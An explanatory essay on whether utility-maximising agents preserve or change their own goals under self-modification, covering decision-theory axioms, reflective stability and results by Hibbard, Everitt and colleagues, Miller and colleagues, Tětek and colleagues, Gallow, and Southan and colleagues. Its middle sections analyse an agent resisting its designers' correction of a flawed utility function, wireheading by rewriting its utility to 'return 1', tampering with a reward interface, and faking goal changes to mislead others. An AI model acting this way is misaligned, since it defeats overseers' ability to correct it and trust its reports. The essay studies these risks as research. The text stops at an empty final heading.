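# Whether a utility-maximising agent can coherently reflect on and extrapolate its own values

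## The question and the ideas it rests on

A utility-maximising agent uses a utility function to assign a number to each outcome, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. Economists and philosophers use this model to study rational choice in people, and computer scientists use it to design and analyse machines. They usually assume that the agent's actions don't change its utility function. The model is harder to apply when an agent can rewrite its own values, expects them to change whatever it does, or wonders what it would value if it had thought for longer. Decision theorists, moral philosophers and researchers in agent foundations (the mathematical study of idealised agents) have each worked on parts of this problem.

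The running example is an agent that values only paperclips. A technician offers to edit its program so that it would value only staples, leaving its knowledge, skill and resources unchanged. The agent can accept or decline. Paperclips are a stock example of an arbitrary goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) lists making them alongside counting the grains of sand on Boracay and calculating the decimals of pi. Staples are just as arbitrary, so nobody will be tempted to decide the case by asking which goal is nobler.

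The question of stability is whether an agent able to change its values would keep the ones it has.

Judging any edit requires self-modelling, because the agent has to reason about what its successor, the agent that acts next, will believe and want. This looks easy in the staples case. It is much harder if the technician offers to leave the goal alone and make the agent a far better reasoner, because an agent that could work out all of its cleverer successor's choices in advance would already be that clever. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) adopts the Vingean principle, which requires an account of trust in a successor to allow for the agent's inability to predict what the successor will do. The agent must instead base its trust on more abstract reasoning about what kind of agent the successor is.

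Extrapolation raises the questions of whether there is a definite answer to what the agent would value after reflection, and whether the agent has any reason to follow that answer now. Even the goal of making paperclips leaves open whether a plastic clip counts, or one too small to hold paper. Reflection might settle such cases differently depending on what the agent happened to consider first. The difficulty is clearer with people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences notes that there seems to be no easy way to determine a person's "ideally considered" preferences from the ones they have.

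Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. An agent could refuse every change to its goal and still have no sound way to show that a smarter successor will serve that goal. Even if it could do both, there might be no fact about what it would value on reflection.

### Utility and expected utility

A utility function gives each outcome, or each whole history of the world, a number, such that the agent prefers the option with the higher expected number. The expected utility of an act is a weighted average. Take each outcome the act might have, multiply its utility by its probability given the act, and add up the results:

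EU(A) = Σ P(o, given A) × U(o)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Taking it means staying dry but encumbered in any weather, which the walker rates at 5. Leaving it at home means getting wet if it rains, rated 0, or staying dry and unencumbered if it does not, rated 10. Leaving it therefore has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, while taking it has an expected utility of 5, so the walker should take it.

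To choose under uncertainty, an agent needs to know how much better one outcome is than another, as well as how the outcomes rank. Suppose the walker rates the same three outcomes at 4, 2 and 8. Dry and free is still best and wet is still worst. But leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so leaving it becomes the better choice.

In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard method for measuring how far apart options are on a utility scale, which uses preferences over lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates the method with a traveller who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The method finds the odds at which the traveller is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery whose prizes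 are Cardiff and Amsterdam. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that this works for a whole system of preferences if, and only if, the preferences meet four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
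- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then mixing each of them with the same chance of some third option C leaves that order in place.

Any agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. The theorem concerns lotteries with known odds. Leonard Savage later proved a similar result that uses the agent's own degrees of belief instead of known odds.

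Not everyone accepts that rationality requires the axioms. Maurice Allais found a pattern of choice that violates Independence and that many people endorse on reflection. In one version, people often prefer a certain 2,400 dollars to a gamble with 33 chances in 100 of 2,500 dollars, 66 chances of 2,400 and one chance of nothing. Yet the same people prefer 33 chances in 100 of 2,500 dollars to 34 chances of 2,400. The second pair of options is the first pair with 66 chances of 2,400 dollars removed from each option, so under Independence the preference should not reverse. No utility function fits both choices. Anyone who chooses this way is therefore not a utility maximiser, and results about utility maximisers do not apply to them without further argument.

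The theorem leaves the unit and zero point of the utility scale open, as they are for temperature, which can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number and adding a constant changes none of the agent's choices, so the traveller's holidays could score 1, 4 and 5 instead of 0, 3/4 and 1. An outcome therefore has no absolute utility, and one person's 10 cannot be compared with another's 10.

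The paperclip agent's utility function and the staple function that would replace it have no common unit, since multiplying every staple utility by a thousand would leave the edited agent's choices exactly the same. A technician therefore can't justify the edit by arguing that staples are cheap and the agent would get far more utility from making them. The claim that the agent would be "better off" is meaningless without a way to compare the two scales, and the axioms don't provide one.

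Saying that an agent values only paperclips also leaves open how its utility depends on them. *Paperclip maximizer*, an article on the online reference site Arbital, uses a utility function that grows in direct proportion to the number of paperclips and the time each one lasts. An agent with this function would give up one certain paperclip for a one per cent chance of two hundred equally durable ones. Another agent that values only paperclips could refuse that gamble because each extra paperclip adds less utility for it than the last, and both agents would satisfy the axioms.

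### Goals, policies and edits

A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it expects the pursuit to serve a final goal. The paperclip agent may spend years acquiring steel wire without giving wire any weight in its utility function. If it learns that plastic makes more clips per dollar, it will stop acquiring wire at once, but its values will not have changed. Bostrom points out that an intelligent agent will routinely revise its subgoals as it learns. The staples edit is different because it replaces the final goal.

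The agent's policy specifies the action it would take for every observation it might make. Demski and colleagues count memory as part of the observation, so a policy covers what the agent would do given everything it has seen. They model self-modification as an action that sets particular entries in the policy. The staples edit changes the entry for "a coil of wire has arrived" from "bend it into clips" to "cut it into staples", and makes similar changes for a great many other observations. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, because a real machine would edit its source code and the new responses would follow from that.

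Self-modification in the broad sense covers any action that changes how the agent will later choose, whether by altering its policy directly or by altering its beliefs or utility function. It can be hard to tell from outside which of these has changed. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem shows that preferences meeting certain conditions can be represented by a utility function, and an agent can meet those conditions without storing utilities anywhere. *Values*, an introduction to the topic for agent foundations, treats the utility function as an idealisation that most real agents will not literally have. Such an agent may have no single line of code to swap. "Making it value staples" then means changing it, by any means, so that a utility function based on staples describes its choices.

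An agent's utility function must also be defined in terms of the agent's own model of the world. If that model contains only atoms and no paperclips, a function that counts paperclips has nothing to count.

### What the axioms leave open

Each of the four axioms constrains the preferences an agent holds at a single time, and none restricts how those preferences may change. The agent ranks worlds by their paperclips before the edit and by their staples after it, and both rankings satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence.

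The usual defence of Transitivity, the money-pump argument, involves a series of choices but assumes that the agent's preferences stay fixed throughout. Someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will trade A for B, then B for C, and then pay a little to get back to A, ending up where they started but with less money. A trader could repeat the cycle until they had no money left. Because the argument holds preferences fixed, it does not constrain how they change over time. An agent that wants paperclips on Monday and staples on Tuesday might also lose money by paying to swap back and forth, but its preferences would not violate an axiom on either day.

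Changes of belief are easier to model. A person who comes to think that fluoride prevents cavities will start to prefer fluoride toothpaste, and will lose that preference if they stop believing it. Richard Jeffrey modelled such changes by keeping the agent's valuation of complete possible worlds fixed and changing only the probabilities. The agent's new preferences are the ones it already had conditional on the news. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the model requires the valuation of worlds to stay fixed. The staples edit changes that valuation.

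Suppose that declining the edit would lead to 1,000 paperclips and no staples, and accepting it would lead to 10 paperclips and 1,000 staples. Declining scores higher under the paperclip function, by 1,000 to 10, while accepting scores higher under the staple function, by 1,000 to 0. Expected utility theory can be applied with either function, but it doesn't determine which one to use. The post *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014) explains that, in general, standard decision theory does not specify which utilities a person should use now if they know their utilities will change. Answering that question requires an extra assumption, either about how the agent works or about what rationality requires of it.

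### Reflective consistency and reflective stability

One way to test an agent's standards is to apply them to the agent itself, by letting it design its successor and seeing what it approves. An agent is reflectively consistent if, by its own standards, it approves of a successor that thinks as it does. It is reflectively stable if it approves *only* of successors that think as it does in the relevant respect.

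Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* distinguishes reflective consistency from reflective stability with the example of a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option whose expected utility is good enough, without looking for the best. Suppose a satisficer accepts any plan that it expects to yield at least 100 paperclips. It would approve building another satisficer that it expects to make 120, so it is reflectively consistent. But it would also approve building a maximiser that it expects to make 5,000. It is not reflectively stable, because its standards give it no reason to insist on a successor that satisfices. Satisficing may disappear at the first redesign, perhaps only because the agent happened to consider the maximiser's design first.

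Some agents fail even the weaker test. A causal decision theorist rates acts by what they cause. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would leave the open one, and nothing otherwise. The causal decision theorist takes both boxes, because its choice can't change what is in the closed one. But if the same agent designs its successor before the predictor makes its prediction, the design will affect what the predictor puts in the closed box, so the agent will build a successor that takes only that box. Demski and colleagues consider a decision theory in some sense inconsistent if it recommends its own replacement.

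The phrase "in the respect in question" is needed because an agent might be stable in its final goal but willing to replace its hardware, memory and method of making decisions. Demski and colleagues add that any claim of stability is relative to a stated range of possible modifications, since an agent that would reject every modification in one range might accept one from a wider range. Yudkowsky's example of a stable property is a utility function that counts only paperclips, and the theorems on goal preservation concern the conditions under which he is right.

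Stable values are not necessarily good ones. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, compares the paperclip agent with a Gandhi who is offered a pill that would make him want to kill. If they refuse to change, they do so on the basis of their current values, and the reasoning is the same whether those values are admirable or worthless. Yudkowsky contrasts this with ordinary defects, such as misunderstanding general relativity or crashing at the sight of a dolphin picture, which a self-improving machine has reason to fix by its own standards. Those standards give it no such reason to stop wanting paperclips, even if its makers had hoped it would want human flourishing.

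Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, agreed with this in a comment on Yudkowsky's page but doubted that designers must therefore get every such setting right at the start. They could instead build a system that defers to the judgements people would endorse on reflection, and let it adopt better settings later. That would save the designers some work, but it would also make the system's conduct depend on an answer to the extrapolation question as applied to human beings.

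## Why an agent that judges by its present goals tends to keep them

The paperclip agent's refusal of the staples edit follows from an argument that two computer scientists, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Steve Omohundro, made in the 2000s. Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including its utility function, but only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. The proof has to use the machine's current utility function, so the machine can rewrite that function only if the rewrite is "useful according to the present utility function" (Schmidhuber, quoted in Hibbard 2012, *Model-based Utility Functions*). Omohundro made his argument without mathematics and applied it to intelligent systems in general. He counted goal preservation, an agent's tendency to protect its present final goals from change, among their basic drives.

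The argument has four premises:

1. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, and it calculates this with the utility function it has when it picks.
2. Changing that function is one of the available actions, and the agent can foresee that its successor will act on the new function.
3. A successor that wants what the agent wants now will bring about more of it than a successor that wants something else.
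4. The change brings no side benefit, by the agent's present standards, that makes up the difference.

If all four hold, the agent will keep its function. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, give the example of a paperclip maker that considers switching to thumbtacks. Because it hasn't switched yet, it compares the two goals by which would lead to more paperclips, so it will probably keep its current goal.

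Expected utility theory doesn't specify which utility function should judge the edit. The argument answers this from how the agent works, since it still uses the paperclip function when it makes the choice. The agent need not be attached to its own character or dislike change. It keeps its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips, which is also why it buys steel wire, and it would give up either if that led to more paperclips still. This is a prediction about what such an agent would do. Whether it would be irrational to do otherwise is a separate question, and Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires goal preservation.

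### Hibbard's proposition

Hibbard had designed a kind of utility function that was meant to stop an agent from deceiving itself by tampering with its own observations. He then had to ask whether the agent might edit the function and deceive itself after all. To answer this, he defined a policy that takes the history so far, h, and returns both an action a′ and the policy π′ that the agent will use next. The value of a policy π is

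v(π, h) = u(h) + γ × v(π′, ha′)

where u(h) is the utility of the history so far, a number between 0 and 1, and ha′ is that history with the new action added. The discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less. To value a policy just after an action, the agent averages over the observations that might come next. Hibbard's agent follows a policy π* that always picks the action and next policy with the highest value.

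His Proposition 4 is that π* always picks itself as the next policy. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history the agent could do strictly better by switching to a different policy. The new policy must then do better than π* after at least one possible next observation. But after every observation, π* chooses the best available pair of action and next policy, so the new policy can't do better.

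Hibbard assumes that the discount factor stays constant, that the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict gain. He defends the last assumption by asking why an agent would go to the effort of modifying itself for no improvement. But without that assumption, the proof shows only that at least one of the best policies leaves itself unchanged, and an agent might follow an equally good policy that does not.

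Hibbard argues that the proposition doesn't stop an agent from improving its predictions, even though a better way of predicting is also a change. The agent learns to predict better by looking back at what it has observed, and that learning is already part of how it works. It can't judge a new way of predicting by looking ahead, because it would have to use its old predictions to do so, but it can properly judge changes to its utility function or discount factor that way.

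### Three ways to value the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved a stronger result and showed which kinds of agent it does not cover. At every step in their model, the agent chooses an action in the world and either the policy or the utility function it will use from the next step on. They deliberately let the agent make any edit to itself, which is more than a real machine could do. If an agent with unlimited power to edit itself would not misuse that power, an agent with less would not either.

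Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface, and whose utility at each step is the reward the interface reports. The agent finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with "return 1" by typing a command. The new function gives the highest possible score whatever happens. Will the agent use the command?

The answer depends on how the agent values the future. Everitt and colleagues ask which utility function it uses to score future events, and which policy it expects to choose its future actions. They define three kinds of agent:

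- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its present function and assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions, whatever edits it makes.
- A *realistic* agent also scores the future with its present function, but it predicts the actions that its edited successor will really take.

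Suppose the paperclip agent has a discount factor of 0.9, and its present function scores each step of work 0.8 and each step of idling 0. The agent can switch to the function "return 1", which would give it no reason to work, and suppose it would then idle forever. If it keeps its present function, it can expect a total of 0.8 + 0.72 + 0.648 + … = 0.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 8. All three kinds of agent calculate the same value for this option.

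The three agents value the edit differently. An agent can work in the same step as it makes the edit, so a realistic agent counts 0.8 for that step and nothing afterwards. A hedonistic agent counts 1 for every step, because the new function will return 1 even for idling, and so values the edit at 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. An ignorant agent expects to go on working as before, and so values it at 8.

| Agent | Function that scores the future | Value of keeping | Value of editing | Choice |
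|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Present | 8 | 0.8 | Keeps its function |
| Hedonistic | Future | 8 | 10 | Edits |
| Ignorant | Present | 8 | 8 | Either |

The three theorems extend this pattern to every case that fits the model. Theorem 14 shows that a hedonistic agent can do no better than switch to "return 1", which gives it the highest possible value, 1 / (1 − γ), after any history. Theorem 15 shows that an edit doesn't change the value an ignorant agent calculates, so the agent has no reason either to damage itself or to avoid doing so. Theorem 16 shows that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by its original utility function.

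The edit yields 0.8 by the original utility function, whichever agent makes it. The hedonistic agent therefore gives up nine-tenths of its expected paperclip utility for a higher number on a different scale. Everitt and colleagues restrict every utility function to values from 0 to 1, which lets the agent compare the two numbers, but its choice still depends on an arbitrary unit. If we multiply the paperclip function by 1.25, a step of work scores 1, and the hedonistic agent becomes indifferent between keeping and editing its function, at 10 each. The realistic agent's figures become 10 for keeping and 1 for editing, and the ignorant agent's become 10 for both, so neither agent's preference changes.

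A designer could build any of the three. Everitt and colleagues think that designers who forget about self-modification are likely to build one of the two faulty kinds, ignorant or hedonistic. If the designers assume that an agent's actions can never affect the agent itself, it will typically be ignorant. Everitt and colleagues consider the hedonistic kind more dangerous, because after modifying itself it might care only about surviving to keep enjoying its score. They leave open whether this would happen or whether the agent would instead not care about being switched off.

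### The proof of Theorem 16

The proof is by induction. It shows that the agent acts optimally at the first step, and that if it does so at any step, it will do so at the next.

The theorem assumes the first part, since the agent starts with an optimal policy. For the second, suppose the agent is acting optimally at some step and is choosing its policy for the next one. Suppose also that one candidate policy would act badly, by the original utility function, after one of the possible next observations. The agent could instead take the same action in the world and keep its original policy. That would be at least as good after every possible observation, and strictly better after the one where the candidate would act badly. Since the agent gives every observation a positive probability, choosing the candidate has a lower expected utility than keeping the original policy, so an agent that acts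 optimally won't choose it.

This fills the gap in Hibbard's result. Everitt and colleagues don't need to assume that the agent prefers its present policy when policies tie, because any policy that ties with the original must also act optimally. They also note that Hibbard's proposition holds for ignorant agents too, so it can't show that an agent is safe from careless edits.

Under Theorem 16, the agent may still modify itself. It may rewrite its code to run faster, or even adopt a different utility function if that would lead to equally good actions. Everitt and colleagues see this as a reason not to build a penalty for self-modification into the utility function, since it would be hard to write one that spared the useful changes. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) tests the same point with a simulated agent that can create a successor with a different reward for one of two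 kinds of work. With the new reward set at 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5, the agent created the successor in some runs and not in others, and the sequence of work was otherwise the same. At 2.0 or more, the agent never created that successor.

The theorem's most important assumption is what Everitt and colleagues call modification-independence. The agent's utility depends on what happens in the world and not on which edits it has made to itself, so the agent can't value having a particular goal for its own sake. Its beliefs about what it will observe next don't depend on its edits either, which rules out anyone noticing an edit and reacting to it. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what each edit would do to it. Everitt and colleagues regard this as a gap and would like a version in which the agent has to learn these effects.

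The theorem also covers only the situations that the agent's own choices lead to. A successor may have a rule for doing something absurd in a situation that only different choices would lead to. The agent has no reason to remove that rule, because it does no harm as long as the agent carries out the actions it chooses.

A realistic agent could still cheat at chess. The theorem shows that it won't replace its utility function, but that function counts whatever reward the interface reports, and the agent might tamper with the interface so that it reports wins. Keeping the original function also isn't always desirable. If the designers made a mistake in it and want to correct it, the agent will resist, because the correction is worse by its present standards. An agent programmed to try unfamiliar actions occasionally in order to learn might remove that habit because it lowers expected utility.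 An agent that was supposed to acquire its values gradually might stop the learning.

### When changing a goal serves the goal

Omohundro recognised that an agent would sometimes have reason to change its utility function. It might have a preference about the form of the function itself, or need the memory that the function takes up. It might also gain from how others respond to the change. In his example, an agent deters an attack by adding a desire for revenge, even revenge that would leave it worse off, and revealing this to its opponent.

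Miller and colleagues develop this last case and set out three conditions that they think cover most situations in which an agent would want to change its goals. The agent must expect to do better by its old utility function if it adopts a new one. It must care about how other agents will treat it. Those agents must also be able to observe at least part of its utility function.

In their simplest example, a person called Alice can be nice or mean to the agent, and it promises to reward her if she is nice. But once she has been nice, the agent gains nothing by rewarding her. Suppose Alice's help is worth 1,000 paperclips and the reward would use up 100. Alice can see that the paperclip agent won't reward her, so she doesn't help, and the agent gets nothing. If it could visibly edit itself so that it hated breaking promises, Alice would help, and the agent would end up with 900 paperclips.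 The edit is better by the paperclip function, even though the edited agent would sometimes give up paperclips to keep its word. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, mention a similar exception, an agent that changes its goals so that it will always honour contracts.

An agent might adopt a goal to mislead its enemies. If the paperclip agent expects to meet hostile agents later, it could visibly edit itself to hate green paperclips. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, which would increase the number of paperclips.

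None of this contradicts Theorem 16, because Alice sees the edit and acts differently as a result, which the theorem's assumption of modification-independence rules out. The original argument's fourth premise fails here because the edit has a side benefit that outweighs its drawbacks. Miller and colleagues accept that an agent far more powerful than everyone around it would have little reason to change its goals. An agent with a few powerful neighbours would probably make some changes, and they argue that one struggling to survive among many equals would abandon almost all of its original goal.

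The paperclip agent gains less from changing its goal the less others believe the change is real. Alice has reason to doubt it, because the agent would do even better if it convinced her without really changing. The agent could also hide a program that would restore its old goal later. Alice and others will therefore want evidence that is hard to fake. The change also wouldn't be worth making if the agent had an easier way to bind itself, such as a contract that a court would enforce.

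Even an edit that everyone believes has happened can leave the agent worse off. In a negotiation over how to split 100 dollars, an agent that can't bear to receive less than 80 may well get 80, but two such agents will fail to agree and get nothing. A commitment to honesty can also hurt the agent. Suppose it defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and only raid the surrounding fields if they can't tell which it is. An agent that can't lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever it is, so its silence reveals that the castle is weak. If the agent would rather have its fields raided every time than lose the castle half the time, it is better off being known as a liar.

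Miller and colleagues also show how a series of self-edits, each sensible by the agent's goals at the time, can end in disaster for its original goal. A paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each edits itself to value both objects equally because it expects to end up with more of its original object. They then meet a powerful agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its values. They agree because, by their shared values, the thumbtacks that the three could make together are worth the loss of every paperclip. The agent that began as a paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the world of paperclips.

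The agent could have protected itself by including in its first edit a rule against any later edit that was worse by its original utility function. But its ally would then have had less reason to trust it, since an agent that still judges by its old goal might find a reason to abandon the new one. An agent that judges each edit only by its present goals has no general guarantee that its original goals will survive.

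### Agents that make small mistakes

Theorem 16 is about an agent that always chooses the best action. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) found that how safe a nearly optimal agent is depends on what kind of mistakes it makes. They considered agents that choose slightly worse actions than the best, have a slightly wrong utility function, have slightly wrong beliefs, or discount the future too steeply. The damage can grow over time only when the agent chooses slightly worse actions.

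An agent is an ε-optimiser if its choices lose it no more than ε in expected discounted utility. Suppose that ε is 0.1, the discount factor is 0.9, and work scores 1 per step, so the agent can expect at most 10. Consider a plan to work for 44 steps and then idle forever. Idling loses the agent the full 10 as measured from the 45th step, but only 0.9⁴⁴ × 10, or about 0.097, as measured from the first. This is within the limit of 0.1, so the agent may adopt a policy that leads to permanent idling through a chain of successors.

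If the agent couldn't edit itself, it would choose again at the 45th step. Idling would then cost it 10, far more than it tolerates, so it would keep working. With self-modification, a choice that looked nearly perfect at the start can commit its successors to a terrible one. In general, the expected loss at step t can be as large as

ε / γᵗ⁻¹, up to a maximum of 1 / (1 − γ).

With the numbers above, the limit on the loss is 0.1 at the first step, about 0.29 at the 11th and about 1.0 at the 23rd, and it reaches 10 by the 45th. The limit rises faster if the agent discounts the future more steeply, because later losses then count for less when judged from the start.

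The other mistakes don't build up in this way. If an agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step, it loses at most 2ε / (1 − γ), however long it runs. With an error of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.9, that is 0.2 out of 10. An error of 0.01 in its beliefs can lose it more, up to about 1.65, but that limit doesn't grow with time either. This is because Theorem 16 applies to a perfect optimiser with a slightly wrong function as well as to one with the right function, so the agent won't let its function get worse or let anyone correct it.

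These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent would decline like this. Their agent doesn't reason explicitly about its own tendency to make mistakes, and they ask whether an agent that did would be more reluctant to edit itself. The decline matters only to someone who gives later steps more weight than the agent's discounting does, because by the agent's own reckoning at the start, it never loses more than ε. But Tětek and colleagues point out that designers might care about the long run and add discounting only to make planning manageable.

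Setting ε to zero gives a shorter proof of Theorem 16. Tětek and colleagues say that the theorem then holds only "almost surely" (with probability 1), and that Everitt and colleagues were wrong to state it without that qualification. The difference matters only if the agent thinks some observations have zero probability. In both models, the set of possible observations is finite and each has a probability above zero, so the two versions are equivalent.

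### Goals chosen at random

The theorems assume that the agent doesn't care about its edits for their own sake, but some possible goals do involve them. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow describes an agent with two buttons whose only goal is to press the left one as often as possible. Pressing the left button changes its goal to pressing the right one as often as possible, and pressing the right button changes it back. The agent should press the left button, because it can't make any progress towards its goal without losing that goal.

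Gallow asks how common such exceptions are. Omohundro and Bostrom held that, for a wide range of possible goals, an agent would protect the goals it has. Gallow tests this by supposing that an agent's goals are drawn at random. Before the draw, every possible world has the same expected value for the agent, and its actual value is as likely to be above that figure by a given amount as below it by the same amount. The value of each world is drawn independently of the others.

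He then considers an agent that can keep or change its desires before choosing between two prizes, A and B. If it changes its desires, it will certainly choose B. If it keeps them, it will choose whichever prize it prefers.

Suppose first that the agent cares only about which prize it gets. If it prefers A, it should keep its desires, and if it prefers B, keeping or changing them makes no difference. So it never has a reason to change them, which is a small example of Theorem 16.

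Gallow also allows the agent to care about whether its desires change. It must then compare changing its desires and getting B with the better of two outcomes in which it keeps them, one where it gets A and one where it gets B. The better of the two is more likely than not to beat the single alternative, so Gallow concludes that the agent is "more than 50% likely" to keep its desires. He gives no exact figure, but if all three values come independently from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, and the probability is 2/3.

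This tendency is fairly weak, since one such agent in three would choose to change. It also depends on the options. If the agent could make a second edit, which led it to choose A, two of the four possible outcomes would involve keeping its desires, and the probability of keeping them would fall to 1/2. This would still count as a bias in Gallow's sense. In a comment on his draft, he explained that he calls an agent biased towards a choice if the probability of its making that choice is greater than one divided by the number of options.

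The assumption that the values are independent also works against goal preservation, because it means we can't infer how much an agent values paperclips made after an edit from how much it values those made before. Under most goals that people discuss, including the paperclip goal, an outcome counts the same whether it comes before or after the edit. The closer an agent comes to caring only about the prize, the closer it comes to the first version of the choice, where it never has a reason to change.

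Gallow expects the same tendency in many other decisions, but he doesn't claim to have shown how often it appears. He knows of a natural way to assign probabilities to desires, but not to the decisions an agent might face. The published version of his paper, *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), still concludes that there is a bias towards preserving desires. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) draws on his work to argue that predicting which goals agents will pursue requires more substantial assumptions about their nature and motivations than many authors have supposed.

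## Whether giving up a goal can be irrational

A realistic agent refuses the staples edit because of how it scores the future. Omohundro and Bostrom wanted the more general conclusion that rational agents will tend to protect their final goals, almost whatever those goals are. If rationality explains this tendency, an agent that gives up its goal for no further benefit is making a mistake. Southan, Ward and Semler deny that such an agent is making a mistake in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (*Philosophical Studies*, July 2025).

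### The timing argument

Southan and colleagues distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends on the basis of reasons. An agent that counts the grains of sand on Boracay by the quickest method could be perfectly means-rational and still have no good reason to count them.

People who predict goal preservation can't easily appeal to ends-rationality, because they usually accept the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. An ends-rational agent might notice that it has no good reason to want paperclips, and stop wanting them. Any requirement to keep a goal would therefore have to come from means-rationality.

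Suppose Marian's goal is to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. On Monday she can press a button that preserves this goal. She knows that if she doesn't press it, she will wake up on Tuesday without the goal. She paints all day on Monday, doesn't press the button, and spends Tuesday at the beach.

On Monday Marian wanted the wall to be blue and did the painting this required. On Tuesday she did nothing to make it blue, but she no longer wanted it to be. Southan and colleagues conclude that she never failed to take a means required by a goal she had at the time.

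They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, so Marian would also have been rational to press the button. They don't predict that she would leave it alone, but claim that means-rationality permits either choice and so can't be what makes agents hold on to their goals.

Marian might have other reasons to press it, such as being miserable when she gives up on projects. Similarly, if Gandhi believes that killing is wrong, its wrongness gives him a reason to refuse the murder pill, in addition to his goal of not killing. Southan and colleagues set such reasons aside because the prediction about rational agents is supposed to cover agents that have no well-being, and to hold whether or not there are moral truths.

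### Two readings of the requirement

Philosophers disagree about what means-rationality requires. Suppose Marian intends to paint the wall and believes she can't do it without a ladder.

- On the *narrow-scope* reading, if she intends to paint the wall and believes she needs a ladder, rationality requires her to intend to get one.
- On the *wide-scope* reading, rationality requires her to avoid a combination: intending to paint the wall, believing she needs a ladder, and not intending to get one.

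Under the wide-scope reading, she can comply by getting a ladder or by giving up her plan to paint the wall. Under the narrow-scope reading, she must get the ladder as long as she intends to paint, but the requirement no longer applies if she gives up the plan.

On Monday evening, Marian intends the wall to be blue, believes that this will happen only if she presses the button, and doesn't intend to press it. Both readings forbid that combination. The wide-scope reading seems to favour Southan and colleagues, since it treats dropping a goal as one way of being rational. Marian could meet its requirement by giving up her goal when she decides against pressing, but in the example she keeps it until morning.

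The narrow-scope reading has a well-known problem of its own. If having a goal gave people a reason to take the means to it, they could create reasons for terrible acts just by adopting terrible goals. In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz denies that a murderer can give himself a reason to poison someone by making it his goal to kill them. If he is right, Marian's goal doesn't by itself give her a reason to press the button either.

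Marian could still be incoherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* discusses a woman who wants a gin and tonic and wrongly believes that the liquid in front of her is gin. On one theory, she has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, but if she intends to, her intentions at least fit her beliefs and desires. Marian's intentions on Monday evening don't fit her beliefs and desires, because she wants the wall to be blue, knows what that takes, and won't do it.

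### The delay objection

The obvious objection is therefore that Marian acts irrationally on Monday, when she declines to press the button. Keeping the goal is a necessary means to a blue wall, and she rejects that means while she still wants the wall to be blue. Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection.

They agree that an agent is normally irrational if it arranges to lack something it will need. If Marian throws away her paint on Monday, then on Tuesday she will still want a blue wall but be unable to paint one. But they make an exception when what she will lack is the goal itself. In that case the failure comes only after the goal has gone, so she never fails to achieve a goal she has at the time.

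This answer makes irrationality depend on whether a failure eventually occurs under the right goal, which seems to be the wrong test. If an earthquake knocks the wall down on Monday night, Marian will fail to paint it, but she won't have been irrational. If she throws away her paint and a neighbour happens to bring her more, she will have been irrational even though she succeeds. In both cases we judge her by what she did about the means when she had the choice. By that test, her decision about the button was a mistake when she made it, whatever she wants on Tuesday.

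Southan and colleagues also distinguish between failing to meet a goal and failing to meet one's own goal. Suppose Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her, but she abandons the goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. A critic would say that on Monday she should have compared how many slices she would refuse under each choice, which was none if she kept the goal and one if she dropped it. Southan and colleagues instead count failures to meet her own goal, and there are none under either choice, because she no longer had the goal when she refused the cake.

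### Which goal scores the future

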